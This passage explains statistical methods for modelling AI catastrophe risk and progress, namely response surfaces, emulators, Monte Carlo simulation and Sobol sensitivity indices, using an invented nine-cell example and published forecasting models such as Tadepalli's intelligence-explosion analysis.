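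No data can settle either the 0.002 or the rate at which hazard rises with *x*, and the results depend heavily on that rate. If the central cell stays at 8.7 percent but each order of magnitude only doubles the hazard, the risk runs from 2.4 percent in the slowest cell to 32 percent in the fastest. If each order of magnitude instead multiplies the hazard by ten, the risk runs from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent. An analyst could therefore make fast growth look harmless or fatal by choosing the function.

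The usual defence is that such functions are for comparing scenarios and policies, and that a comparison can hold even when the level of risk is wrong. In Gan's model, for example, safety research must be equally productive for a company to meet both a deadline and a legal limit on risk whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75, 25, 10 or 5 percent, as long as the limit is scaled to match. Barrett and Baum go further and argue that even a model without numbers can show which events to watch and where to intervene.

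The defence holds for the order of the nine cells but not for how much their risks differ. As long as risk rises with *x*, the order stays the same, and raising *a* from 3 to 6 adds more risk than raising *c* from 3 to 5. But the fastest cell is six times as risky as the central one with the original function, less than four times with the flatter one and more than eleven times with the steeper one. A government deciding how much to spend on slowing growth needs to know the size of these differences. Even the order depends on the assumption that a tenfold gain from better algorithms is exactly as dangerous as a tenfold gain from more compute. That is doubtful for misuse, because better algorithms also let many more people afford a dangerous model.

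## Response surfaces

A response surface is a function, fitted to a limited number of model runs, that estimates the model's output (the response) for any combination of drivers within a chosen range. It fills gaps in the nine-cell grid, which has no entry for a world in which training compute grows fourfold a year (*c* = 4) and algorithmic efficiency doubles (*a* = 2). In the invented example, the surface gives a risk of 7.1 percent for that world.

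A surface also has a slope in each direction. Raising *c* from 3 to 3.3 in the central cell increases the risk from 8.7 to 10.2 percent, and raising *a* from 3 to 3.3 has the same effect. In the fastest cell, a 10 percent rise in *c* adds about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 in the central cell.

An analyst can then draw a contour, a line that joins all the combinations with the same risk. In the example, the 10 percent contour is where *c* × *a* = 9.8, so it passes through *c* = 2 with *a* = 4.9, *c* = 3 with *a* = 3.3, and *c* = 5 with *a* = 2. Someone who can't say how fast either driver will grow may still have a view on which side of the line the world will end up, and planners can use it to compare policies.

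### From chemistry to computer models

The statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson set out the method in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (1951). They wanted to find the conditions, such as temperature and reaction time, that give a chemical process its highest yield. Trials take time and materials, so nobody could try every combination. Instead, an experimenter fits a simple function to the results of a few trials, then runs more trials in the direction in which the function rises most steeply. Near the peak, where the surface bends, she switches to a curved function.

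Myers, Khuri and Carter (1986) note in *Response Surface Methodology* that one earlier review traced the idea back to the response curves of the 1930s. By 1986, researchers were applying the method to nuclear energy, defence systems and cancer chemotherapy.

Engineers had a similar problem with computer programs that took hours or days to run. *Computer Experiments* (Koehler and Owen, 1996) mentions simulations of flames, of air flowing over a wing and of the safety of nuclear reactors. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) proposed running such a program a limited number of times and using the results to fit a faster function that predicts its output for other inputs. People in this field call the fitted function a surrogate, an emulator or a metamodel, more or less interchangeably.

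Moving from the laboratory to the computer changes how to interpret the errors. A chemist who repeats a trial gets a slightly different yield, so part of the gap between her surface and her data is noise. Many computer models return the same output every time, so the whole gap comes from fitting a function with the wrong shape. Box and Norman Draper had already studied this kind of error around 1960. According to Myers and colleagues, they argued that experimenters should choose their trials mainly to guard against fitting too simple a function, even when there is also noise.

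### Choosing the runs

Before running anything, the analyst sets a range for each driver and usually converts it to a common scale from −1 to 1. In the example, the three levels of *c* and the three levels of *a* each become −1, 0 and 1. With this coding, a coefficient of 10 means the same thing for compute as for algorithms.

She then has to choose which combinations to run, and this set of combinations is called the design. A full factorial design runs every combination of the levels, as the nine-cell grid does, and needs 243 runs for five drivers at three levels each.

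A central composite design, which Box and Wilson introduced, needs fewer runs than a full three-level grid. It consists of the corners of the range, a pair of runs along each driver's axis, and one or more runs at the centre. The corners show how the drivers act together, and the axis runs show curvature. With five drivers, the design needs 32 corner runs, 10 axis runs and one centre run, for a total of 43, while the full grid needs 243. For two drivers, with the axis runs at −1 and 1, the design is the same as the nine-cell grid. Many experimenters move the axis runs further out, to 1.41 for two drivers, because predictions are then equally precise at equal distances from the centre. In the example, this would mean running the model with *a* at about 1.1 and 8 as well as at 3.

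Chemists repeat the centre run several times to measure noise. This is pointless for a model that contains no randomness, and both designs also suit such models poorly because they use only a few levels of each driver. A Latin hypercube design uses more levels. To plan nine runs, the analyst cuts each driver's range into nine equal slices and places the runs at random so that each slice of each driver contains exactly one run. The model then runs at nine different rates of compute growth instead of three, and the number of runs no longer depends on the number of drivers.

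*Historical Perspective*, the first chapter of Robert Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates*, shows how many runs this can save. Its example is a nine-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. A grid with ten levels of each input would take a billion runs. Even varying the inputs two at a time, with a 10,000-point grid for each of the 36 pairs, would take 360,000 runs, or 100 hours at one second each. Gramacy fitted an emulator to a Latin hypercube of 1,000 runs. For the one pair he compared, the emulator's contours looked identical to those from 10,000 direct calculations, and the same 1,000 runs covered the other 35 pairs.

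### Fitting a quadratic

With the runs complete, the analyst fits a function to them, tests it on runs that she held back, and plots the contours. The traditional choice of function is a quadratic. With *u* as the coded level of compute growth and *v* as the coded level of algorithmic progress, it is

$$y = b_0 + b_1 u + b_2 v + b_{11} u^2 + b_{22} v^2 + b_{12} uv$$

The first coefficient, *b*₀, is the response at the centre of the range. The next two are the slopes there, so *b*₁ is roughly the change in the response when compute growth rises by one level. The squared terms describe curvature. If *b*₁₁ is positive, each further rise in compute growth adds more to the response than the one before. The last term is the interaction, and *b*₁₂ is how much the slope for compute growth changes when algorithmic progress rises by one level. It describes how the effects of the two drivers combine,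 not whether fast compute growth and fast algorithmic progress tend to occur together.

The simplest version leaves out the last three terms, and the surface is then a flat plane. Fitting it to the nine risks of the example by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, gives in percent

$$P = 15.1 + 9.8u + 13.6v$$

In the slowest cell, where *u* and *v* are both −1, this plane gives a risk of about −8 percent, which is impossible. In the fastest cell, it gives 38 percent, compared with the model's 52 percent. Risk curves sharply upwards across the grid, so a plane that matches the average slope is too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

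The full quadratic does better:

$$P = 8.4 + 9.8u + 13.6v + 3.8u^2 + 6.1v^2 + 8.3uv$$

The interaction is nearly as large as the slope for compute because going from *c* = 2 to *c* = 5 adds 5 percentage points of risk when *a* is 1.5 but 38 points when *a* is 6. Every cell is now within 2.2 points of the model's own figure, and none is negative.

Yet this surface has a serious fault, because it shows risk falling as growth rises from the slowest cell, while in the model behind it faster growth always raises the risk. The surface gives a risk of 3.3 percent in the slowest cell, 2.5 percent when algorithmic progress rises to *a* = 3, and 0.9 percent when compute growth rises to *c* = 3 instead.

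Testing the surface on runs left out of the fit shows the problem more clearly. If the analyst leaves out the slowest cell and fits the same quadratic to the other eight, the quadratic predicts a risk of 11.2 percent there, while the model gives 1.3 percent. Leaving out the fastest cell gives a prediction of 41.6 percent instead of 52.1 percent. These are hard tests, because a missing corner lies outside the area that the other runs cover. Still, with six coefficients and nine runs, a close fit to the original data was not strong evidence that the surface is accurate. Repeating the test for each run in turn is one form of cross-validation. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, points out that cross-validation checks the fitted function, and that the accuracy of statistics calculated from the function depends on the function's accuracy in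 a more complicated way.

### The scale of the response

Most of the trouble comes from fitting the probability itself. The alternative is to convert each probability to a cumulative hazard, *H* = −ln(1 − *P*), and fit the logarithm of *H* to the logarithms of *c* and *a*. This gives

$$\ln H = -6.21 + 1.74 \ln c + 1.74 \ln a$$

The plane passes through all nine cells exactly because the example's risk function was built to have this form. But the example still shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Three runs not in a line would have been enough to find the plane's three coefficients, whereas the quadratic in probabilities was fitted to nine runs and still gave the wrong direction for some effects. The logarithmic surface also can't produce an impossible risk, since any value of ln *H* converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

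On this scale the interaction disappears, though the model is the same, because the drivers multiply each other's effect on the hazard and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A statement that compute and algorithms "interact" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the scale. Gramacy's wing is a similar case. His formula for its weight multiplies a power of one input by a power of another, so the two clearly compound each other but don't interact on a logarithmic scale. The regression he fitted to the logarithm of the weight usually left out their interaction, which was correct, though he counted it as a weakness.

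The scale of the drivers also matters, though less here. If the analyst fits ln *H* to the coded levels −1, 0 and 1 instead of their logarithms, the hazard is off by up to 6 percent, because the step from 2 to 3 is proportionally smaller than the step from 3 to 5.

A real model of AI risk will be less tidy than this. Its hazard may depend on the date AI reaches some milestone, or on safety research that has its own growth rate. An analyst should still start with growth factors and hazards in logarithms, because growth compounds and hazards often multiply, and then check the held-back runs for remaining curvature. She should also make the final check in the units that matter to the reader, since a 10 percent error in *H* is about 0.8 percentage points of risk in the central cell and 3.4 in the fastest.

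### Emulators that report their own uncertainty

Analysts usually replace a quadratic with a Gaussian process, because a quadratic has one fixed shape and its formula doesn't show where it is unreliable. A Gaussian process assumes only that the model gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The analyst treats the unknown surface as one draw from a large family of smooth random surfaces and keeps the surfaces that agree with the runs so far.

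The case of a single run shows how it works. Suppose that before running the model she expects the response to be about *μ*, give or take a standard deviation of *σ*, and that the run returns the value *y*. Consider another setting whose response has a correlation of *ρ* with that run. Her estimate there, and the standard deviation around it, become

$$\mu + \rho\,(y - \mu), \qquad \sigma\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

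At a setting the analyst has already run, the correlation *ρ* is 1, so the estimate is *y* and the uncertainty is zero. At a nearby setting, *ρ* might be 0.8, which moves the estimate four fifths of the way from *μ* to *y* and reduces the standard deviation to 0.6*σ*. At a distant setting, *ρ* is close to zero, so the estimate is close to *μ* and the standard deviation is close to *σ*. With many runs, the estimate is a weighted combination of all of them, and she uses the runs to estimate how quickly the correlation falls along each driver.

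The resulting surface passes exactly through every run, which *Design and Analysis of Complex Computer Models* (2022) calls desirable when the model has no randomness. If the model has randomness, she can add a noise term so that the surface passes near the runs. The standard deviation also shows where another run would be most informative, so she can add runs there one at a time rather than fixing the whole design in advance.

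Gaussian processes also have drawbacks. Their coefficients mean little to a reader, who has to look at plots to see the surface's shape. The standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes it take eight times as long. Gramacy insists that an emulator is worthwhile only if it is much faster than the model it replaces. A model that simulates a whole economy or relies on answers from a panel of experts might need one, but the nine-cell example does not, because it takes only a few seconds on a calculator.

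### Where surfaces mislead

All of these methods assume that the response changes smoothly, which may not hold if there is research feedback. In a hypothetical variation on the example, AI begins to accelerate its own development once effective compute has grown by 4.5 orders of magnitude, and this multiplies the cumulative hazard by five. The cell with *c* = 2 and *a* = 6 is just below the threshold and keeps its risk of 14 percent. The cell with *c* = 5 and *a* = 3 is just above it, and its risk rises from 20 to 67 percent. A plane fitted to ln *H*, which was exact without this jump, now gives 23 percent for the first cell and 48 percent for the second, overstating the risk below the threshold and understating it above.

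Fitting a more flexible function to the same nine runs would not solve this, because the runs show only that the jump lies between 4.3 and 4.7 orders of magnitude. A Gaussian process can even make it worse by giving a narrow uncertainty band across the jump, since the usual version assumes the response is equally smooth everywhere. If the analyst suspects a threshold, she can place more runs around it and fit a separate surface on each side. She should also avoid fitting a single surface to averages over two kinds of outcome. In the AI Futures Project's simulations of research taste, for example, some runs had ever faster doublings and others had ever slower ones, and a surface fitted to the average would describe neither group.

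Polynomials are particularly unreliable outside the range of the runs. If algorithms stopped improving (*a* = 1) while compute doubled every year, the example's model would give a risk of 0.7 percent. The quadratic in probabilities gives 9.4 percent, because its curve has turned upwards again. With *c* = 5 and *a* = 20, the quadratic gives a probability of 128 percent. This second case is plausible, since some researchers have estimated past algorithmic progress at about 20× a year.

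A sensible scale prevents absurd results like these, but errors can still be large. The two versions of Whitfill and colleagues' model, one with a constant elasticity and one with an elasticity that falls as compute grows, both fit the existing models closely but forecast very different delays beyond the data. A Gaussian process at least gives wide uncertainty far from any run. It is better to run the model there, if the model can be trusted that far.

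Errors in the underlying model carry over to the response surface, where they are the hardest to notice. The earlier variations on the example's risk function kept the central cell at 8.7 percent but multiplied the hazard by 2 or by 10, instead of 2.7, for each order of magnitude of effective compute. A plane in logarithms fits all three versions perfectly. Their 10 percent contours nearly coincide, at effective compute growth of 9.3× to 10.2× a year, but their 50 percent contours lie at 49× a year in the flattest version, 29× in the original and 15× in the steepest. An emulator fitted to any one version would show almost no uncertainty about the position of the 50 percent contour, because its uncertainty estimate covers only what the model would output if someone ran it, not whether the model is right.

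In other fields, analysts reduce this error by adjusting the model until it matches observations. Gramacy gives the example of epidemics, where researchers cannot release Ebola in a town as an experiment but can tune a simulation to limited data from past outbreaks. There has been no AI catastrophe to tune a model to. An analyst can instead fit a surface to each of several plausible models and plot the same contour from all of them on one chart. The gap between the lines gives some idea of how much the result depends on the choice of model, although the models may share a mistake that the gap would not reveal.

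### Surfaces and interactive models in AI

AI researchers already use fitted surfaces for capability. For example, the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, uses a language model's size and amount of training data to estimate its error in predicting text. The many combinations of size and data that produce the same error form a contour. For each open model they studied, Whitfill and colleagues in effect moved along such a contour to find the least compute that would have produced the same error. Their fit of time horizon to training compute is also a surface, with one driver and the form of a straight line in logarithms. Both surfaces rest on measurements of real AI systems, which is a large advantage over anything fitted to risk.

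Some risk models need no fitting because their equations have an explicit solution. For example, Growiec and Prettner's formula for humanity's expected survival time gives the full response surface over two drivers, the growth rate of the economy and the strength of its side effects. Survival time depends only on the product of the two, so halving the side effects exactly offsets a doubling of growth. The formula does not include the growth of training compute, which is far easier to measure than either driver.

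Interactive models come closer to what a policymaker might use. Whitfill and colleagues released a web application that converts a future path of compute, entered in FLOP or 2025 dollars, into a path of time horizons. For dollar inputs, it assumes that price-performance keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. The application projects capability but not risk. Users also can't set compute growth and algorithmic progress independently, as they can in the nine-cell grid, because the underlying model derives algorithmic progress from compute growth. Gan's takeoff model does give a probability of catastrophe, and readers can run it in their browser on the paper's interactive companion page.

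Tools like these let readers vary assumptions that a printed table would fix. But each setting yields only one point on the surface. To find a contour, a reader would have to try many settings and write down the results, and a single result doesn't show whether a small change in the inputs would matter.

People also tend to change one input at a time, which hides interactions. In the example's slowest cell, the risk is 1.3 percent. Raising only compute growth to its highest level adds 5 percentage points, and raising only algorithmic progress to its highest level adds 12.6. Adding both increases to the starting risk gives about 19 percent for the fastest cell, but the model gives 52 percent. A fitted surface with an interaction term, or a contour plot, would make this interaction easy to see.

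Developers could close most of this gap with little effort. They could run their model at a few hundred settings chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, publish the inputs and outputs as a table, and add contour plots of the two or three drivers that matter most. Other analysts could then fit their own surfaces and check them against runs the developers had held back.

The method may be even more useful where human judgement takes the most effort. The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues required 50 estimates from every expert for one kind of attack, so asking about every combination of drivers would be impractical. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about three possible results of a laboratory trial, which amounts to a response curve with one driver. To cover both compute growth and algorithmic progress, researchers could ask each forecaster about nine combinations in a central composite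 design and fit ln *H* to the answers. A forecaster who sees the central combination twice may well give two different numbers. The designs that Box and Wilson developed for noisy chemistry experiments suit this situation, since repeating the central question would show how much of the variation comes from the drivers and how much from the forecaster.

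## Random sampling and sensitivity analysis

Monte Carlo simulation estimates how uncertainty about a model's inputs affects its output. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, runs the model on those values and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the results form a distribution from which the analyst can calculate a median, a range and the chance that risk exceeds some limit. If the model is slow, she can run the draws through an emulator, which is a faster approximation of the model.

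A grid shows what would follow if compute grew threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, but not how likely that combination is. A simulation assigns a probability to every combination, which is a much stronger claim, and the analyst has to choose those probabilities before sampling begins.

### A distribution for the nine-cell example

Suppose that in the invented example the yearly growth of each driver, in orders of magnitude, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.477, the base-ten logarithm of 3. The standard deviation is 0.15 for training compute and 0.20 for algorithmic efficiency. The two drivers are independent, and each keeps the same growth rate for all four years. These numbers, like the risk function, are invented. With them, 90 percent of the draws fall between 1.7 and 5.3 for *c* and between 1.4 and 6.4 for *a*, roughly the range of the grid.

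One draw might be 0.62 orders of magnitude a year for compute and 0.35 for algorithms, or growth of 4.2× and 2.2× a year. Over four years, effective compute grows by 4 × 0.97 = 3.88 orders of magnitude, and the risk function gives 9.2 percent. The next draw might be 0.40 and 0.80, which gives a risk of 22 percent.

This case is simple enough to solve exactly. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and their variances add, so the standard deviation of *x*, the total growth over four years, is

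$$4\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.20^2} = 1.0$$

| Percentile | Growth of effective compute (orders of magnitude) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2.2 | 1.7% |
| 25th | 3.1 | 4.5% |
| 50th | 3.8 | 8.7% |
| 75th | 4.5 | 16% |
| 95th | 5.5 | 38% |

The average risk is about 13 percent, well above the median, because the fast draws add more risk than the slow ones remove. It is below the grid's average of 15 percent because the grid's extreme corners count as much as its centre. The chance of more than 10,000-fold growth is 43 percent. This figure changes only if the analyst changes a distribution, whereas adding a column to the grid raised the corresponding share of cells from 44 to 58 percent.

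The 95th percentile of risk depends heavily on the assumption that growth rates stay constant. If a new rate were drawn for each driver every year, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, the standard deviation of *x* would halve, and the 95th percentile would fall from 38 to 19 percent. It also depends on the assumption that the drivers are independent, and a positive correlation between them would raise it.

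A simulation with 10,000 draws would typically miss the exact average risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Four times as many draws would halve this error but would not correct a badly chosen distribution.

### How AI forecasters took up the method

Early forecasters who compared computers with the brain usually gave a single date. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

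Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Open Philanthropy report on "biological anchors" replaced the single date with a probability distribution whose median was 2050. Cotra estimated, with high uncertainty, how much compute it would take to train a system like the human brain. She also estimated future algorithmic progress and converted it into an equivalent increase in training compute.

That date has not arrived, but GATE and the updated Davidson model, which set the compute requirement in the same way, now give dates more than 15 years earlier. The update to Davidson's model showed that new growth rates and starting values can move such a forecast by about a decade, even if the comparison with the brain is sound.

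The AI Futures Model estimates the requirement from the performance of current AI systems rather than from the brain. Its forecasters put distributions on the model's parameters and run it many times, but they acknowledge that only some of the values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster chooses their own values, so the same equations produce several forecasts.

They then adjust the results by hand. In December 2025, the model's median date for the Automated Coder under Eli Lifland's parameters was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it leaves out. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His 10th percentile is mid-2027, so his 80 percent interval covers almost 58 years.

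Lifland had good reason to expect mistakes. The AI Futures Project's previous model, from April 2025, had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he had overridden it with 2030. When the group rebuilt the model, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The new equations changed the forecasters' views more than the new evidence did. More draws from the old model could not have shown this shift, because every draw used the old equations.

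Forecasts have since moved earlier again, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder shifting from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the first quarter of 2026. The August 2026 version of the model combines three methods of estimating the compute requirement, and each forecaster chooses how to weight them. Brendan Halstead joined the forecasts with this version. With his parameters, the model gives a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60 and 80 percent.

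For the period after the Automated Coder, Halstead changed the individual simulations. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip production, an effect that could shorten the period. He therefore limited the period in each simulation to two, five or ten years, or set no limit, with equal probability. He also gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays that no one had thought to model. These changes are sensible, but they make the published forecast a personal judgement informed by a simulation rather than a simulation's output. His cut of ten percentage points is also far larger than any error from having too few draws.

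### Which inputs matter most

A simulation with dozens of uncertain inputs gives a wide range of results without showing which inputs cause it. The simplest test is to change one input at a time and leave the others at their central values. In the nine-cell example, raising either *c* or *a* by 10 percent from the centre adds 1.5 percentage points of risk. By this test, the two drivers are equally important, but the test doesn't account for the greater uncertainty about algorithms.

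Varying one input at a time also hides interactions, as the grid's slowest cell showed. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) gives a medical example in which raising the probability of a positive result on either of two tests alone barely changes the probability of disease, but raising both increases it steeply.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid both problems by varying all the inputs at once and dividing up the variance of the output. Let *Y* be the output and *X*ᵢ one of the inputs. The first-order index is

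$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

An analyst could fix compute growth at one value, average the output over all the draws of the other inputs, and repeat this for every other value of compute growth. The numerator measures how much these averages differ, and therefore how much compute growth matters by itself. The index is also the share of the variance that the analyst could expect to remove by learning the true value of *X*ᵢ.

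Each chart in METR's sensitivity analysis plots the median date of 99 percent automation against one parameter, with the other parameters drawn from their distributions. The Sobol index summarises a similar curve, of means instead of medians, in one number.

The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input:

$$T_i = \frac{\mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

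Here *X*₋ᵢ, written with a tilde in the formula, stands for all the inputs except *X*ᵢ. The total index is the share of the variance that would remain if the analyst knew every other input. If the inputs are independent, it is never smaller than the first-order index, and the two are equal when the input's effect simply adds to that of the others. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli note that if an input's total index is close to zero, the analyst can simplify the model by fixing that input at any reasonable value.

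In the example, compute accounts for 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.20²) = 36 percent of the variance in effective compute growth, and algorithms account for the other 64 percent. The first-order and total indices are the same because the logarithms of the two factors add.

The Sobol indices are different when the output is risk. The first-order index is 31 percent for compute and 59 percent for algorithms, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 11 percent or so. The total indices are 41 and 69 percent, which add up to more than 100 because both include the interaction. An analyst who reports Sobol indices therefore has to state which output they refer to.

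Most models need simulation to estimate the indices. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) describes a scheme in which the analyst makes two separate lists of *N* draws. For each input, she copies the first list and replaces only that input's values with those from the second. The input's total index is half the average squared difference between the outputs from the first list and the copy, divided by the output's variance. With *p* inputs this takes (*p* + 2) × *N* runs, or 350,000 for a model with 33 parameters and 10,000 draws.

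### An intelligence explosion in 49 percent of draws

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, written in October 2026 by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, uses these tools to examine whether research feedback would keep AI progress accelerating if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed.

In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Neither is enough alone, because without capability gains progress is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks, and without efficiency gains developers have to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

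An explosion therefore requires two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability, to exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

The efficiency return is the return to research from the feedback models, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The capability return measures, in the same way, how fast progress relaxes the limit set by human work. The table lists the six uncertain inputs, with growth rates in natural logarithms and the corresponding yearly factors in brackets.

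| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, *g*_ν | 0.92 (2.5×) | 0.42–2.02 | Log-normal |
| Growth of research staff, *g*_R | 0.86 (2.4×) | 0.64–1.15 | Log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth, *g*_h | 1.93 (6.9×) | 1.57–2.36 | Log-normal |
| Share of horizon growth due to software, *s* | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Uniform |
| Distribution of work across task lengths, *k* | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Log-uniform |
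| Ease of substituting one task for another, *σ* | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Uniform |

A uniform distribution makes all values in the range equally likely, and a log-uniform distribution makes their logarithms equally likely. The parameter *k* converts time horizons into automation. When *k* is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that previously only people could do. Tadepalli estimated *k* from 96 of METR's tasks that skilled people had completed under timed conditions. The share *s* removes the part of horizon growth that came from more compute, since the thought experiment holds compute fixed.

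At the central values, the efficiency return is 1.07 and the capability return is 3.45, so both conditions hold. Tadepalli then drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Checking just one condition would have overstated the chance of an explosion, because the efficiency condition held in 56 percent of draws and the capability condition in 85 percent.

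The Sobol indices here measure how much each input contributes to the variance in whether a draw produces an explosion. Efficiency growth accounts for 45 percent of that variance and the growth of research staff for 11 percent. The other four inputs account for at most 2 percent each, and the index for horizon growth rounds to zero. No draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of draws in the fifth with the fastest.

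Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove only 24 percent of the variance, so the total index for efficiency growth is 76 percent. This is 31 points higher than its first-order index, and the difference comes from interactions. Interactions are expected because fast efficiency growth produces an explosion only if research staff have not grown even faster and the capability condition also holds.

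The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could slow progress even with unlimited AI labour. If experimental compute counts as a research input, Tadepalli's alternative figure for research growth is 1.15, and the central efficiency return falls to 0.80. The model also leaves out the possibility of an explosion driven by research taste better than any human's, which could speed up progress. The growth rates also come from different periods, since Tadepalli measures staff growth mainly since late 2022, while the main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025.

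### When the distributions are guesses

Critics of Monte Carlo simulation object that it can make guesses look like measurements. Tadepalli's 49 percent comes from 200,000 draws, so its sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points. But Tadepalli warns that the figure is the share of draws that produce an explosion, using distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and not the probability of an explosion.

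The choice of distributions affects the result considerably. The median capability return across the draws is 2.01, below the 3.45 at the central values. Most of the gap arises because the ranges for *k* and *σ* extend much further below their central values than above them. Nobody has directly estimated *σ* for AI researchers working alongside human ones, so its range comes from models of the wider economy and indirect evidence about research.

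Efficiency growth matters more. Tadepalli combined four estimates, giving half the weight to a study of the falling price of running AI models and a sixth to each of the other three. The lowest estimate is only 0.09 a year, far below the range of 0.42 to 2.02 that the combined distribution covers. The result depends heavily on the weights. By a rough calculation, the efficiency condition would hold in about three quarters of draws if the price study were the only source, but in practically none if the lowest estimate were.

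Other conclusions are more robust. The efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80 percent of draws, and this comparison doesn't depend on research staff growth, which appears in both returns. The low index for horizon growth also seems robust. METR's slower trend since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, lies outside the range Tadepalli used but would still leave the central capability return at 2.3.

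Joseph Hart and Pierre Gremaud developed a way to test such conclusions without running the model again. Their method reweights the existing draws, within limits, to find the weights that change a Sobol index the most. An analyst can then see whether a modest change in the distributions would alter the ranking.

In one test, Hart and Gremaud modelled the spread of a contaminant with nine uncertain inputs, each equally likely to take any value within 30 percent of its best estimate. Source strength ranked first in importance. Under one set of weights it dropped to fifth, and under another it was far more important than any other input. Three inputs stayed unimportant throughout.

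A second paper by Hart and Gremaud (2018), *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in a simple model of the atmosphere with six uncertain inputs. Two inputs clearly mattered most, but it was uncertain which of them ranked first, and one input had almost no influence under any of the weights. In both cases, the analyst could safely ignore the least important inputs but could not be sure which input mattered most.

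The method only reweights existing draws, so it cannot show what would happen outside the original ranges. This limitation is serious here because analysts of AI progress disagree about the ranges themselves. The method also searches only near the original distribution, so it could miss the effects of larger changes.

The nine-cell example shows how much the choice of range can matter. If the standard deviation for algorithms is 0.30 instead of 0.20, 90 percent of the draws of *a* fall between about 1 and 9, which is still a narrower range than the published estimates. The median risk stays at 8.7 percent, but the 95th percentile rises from 38 to 56 percent, and algorithms account for 80 percent of the variance in effective compute instead of 64. Swapping the original standard deviations leaves the distribution of risk unchanged, but compute then accounts for 64 percent of the variance and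 algorithms for 36. A government that used the indices to decide which driver to study would then choose compute instead of algorithms.

Analysts can reduce this problem by computing the results under several sets of distributions and publishing them all. Readers could then see the answer if they trust only the study of prices, and how much it changes if they distrust that study. This usually takes little extra computation, because analysts can reweight the existing draws as long as the new distributions stay within the old ranges.

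## Drivers that move together

Companies use compute to search for better algorithms, better algorithms lead to products that earn money, and the money buys more compute. A market crash could slow all of this. The nine-cell grid and the simulations based on it, however, let compute growth and algorithmic progress vary independently. The grid has a cell in which compute grows only 2× a year while algorithms improve 6×, and in the simulation a high draw for compute leaves the odds for algorithms unchanged. Very fast and very slow outcomes are both more likely than independent sampling suggests if the drivers tend to be high or low together, and less likely if progress in one makes up for a shortage of the other.

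### Compute as an input to better algorithms

Researchers test new methods by training models, which takes a great deal of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90 percent went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Whitfill and colleagues propose a rule in which algorithmic progress follows experimental compute. Under this rule, compute growth of 2×, 3× or 5× a year brings algorithmic gains of about 1.9×, 2.8× or 4.6×, respectively.

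Some methods also work better the more compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training transformers and older LSTMs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. In both designs, the reducible part of the error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. These exponents imply every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. A transformer without four improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

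In a revised version of the paper, the total gain by 2023 is 3,360× for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, well below the 22,000× that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for 2012 to 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352×, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7×. Both gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20×.

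The extrapolated total for 2023 is 485× if the gap between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller, and 35,860× if it is 25 percent larger. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total. However, the experiments separate compute from time, which is hard to do with historical data because the compute of notable models has grown at a steady 4.1× a year.

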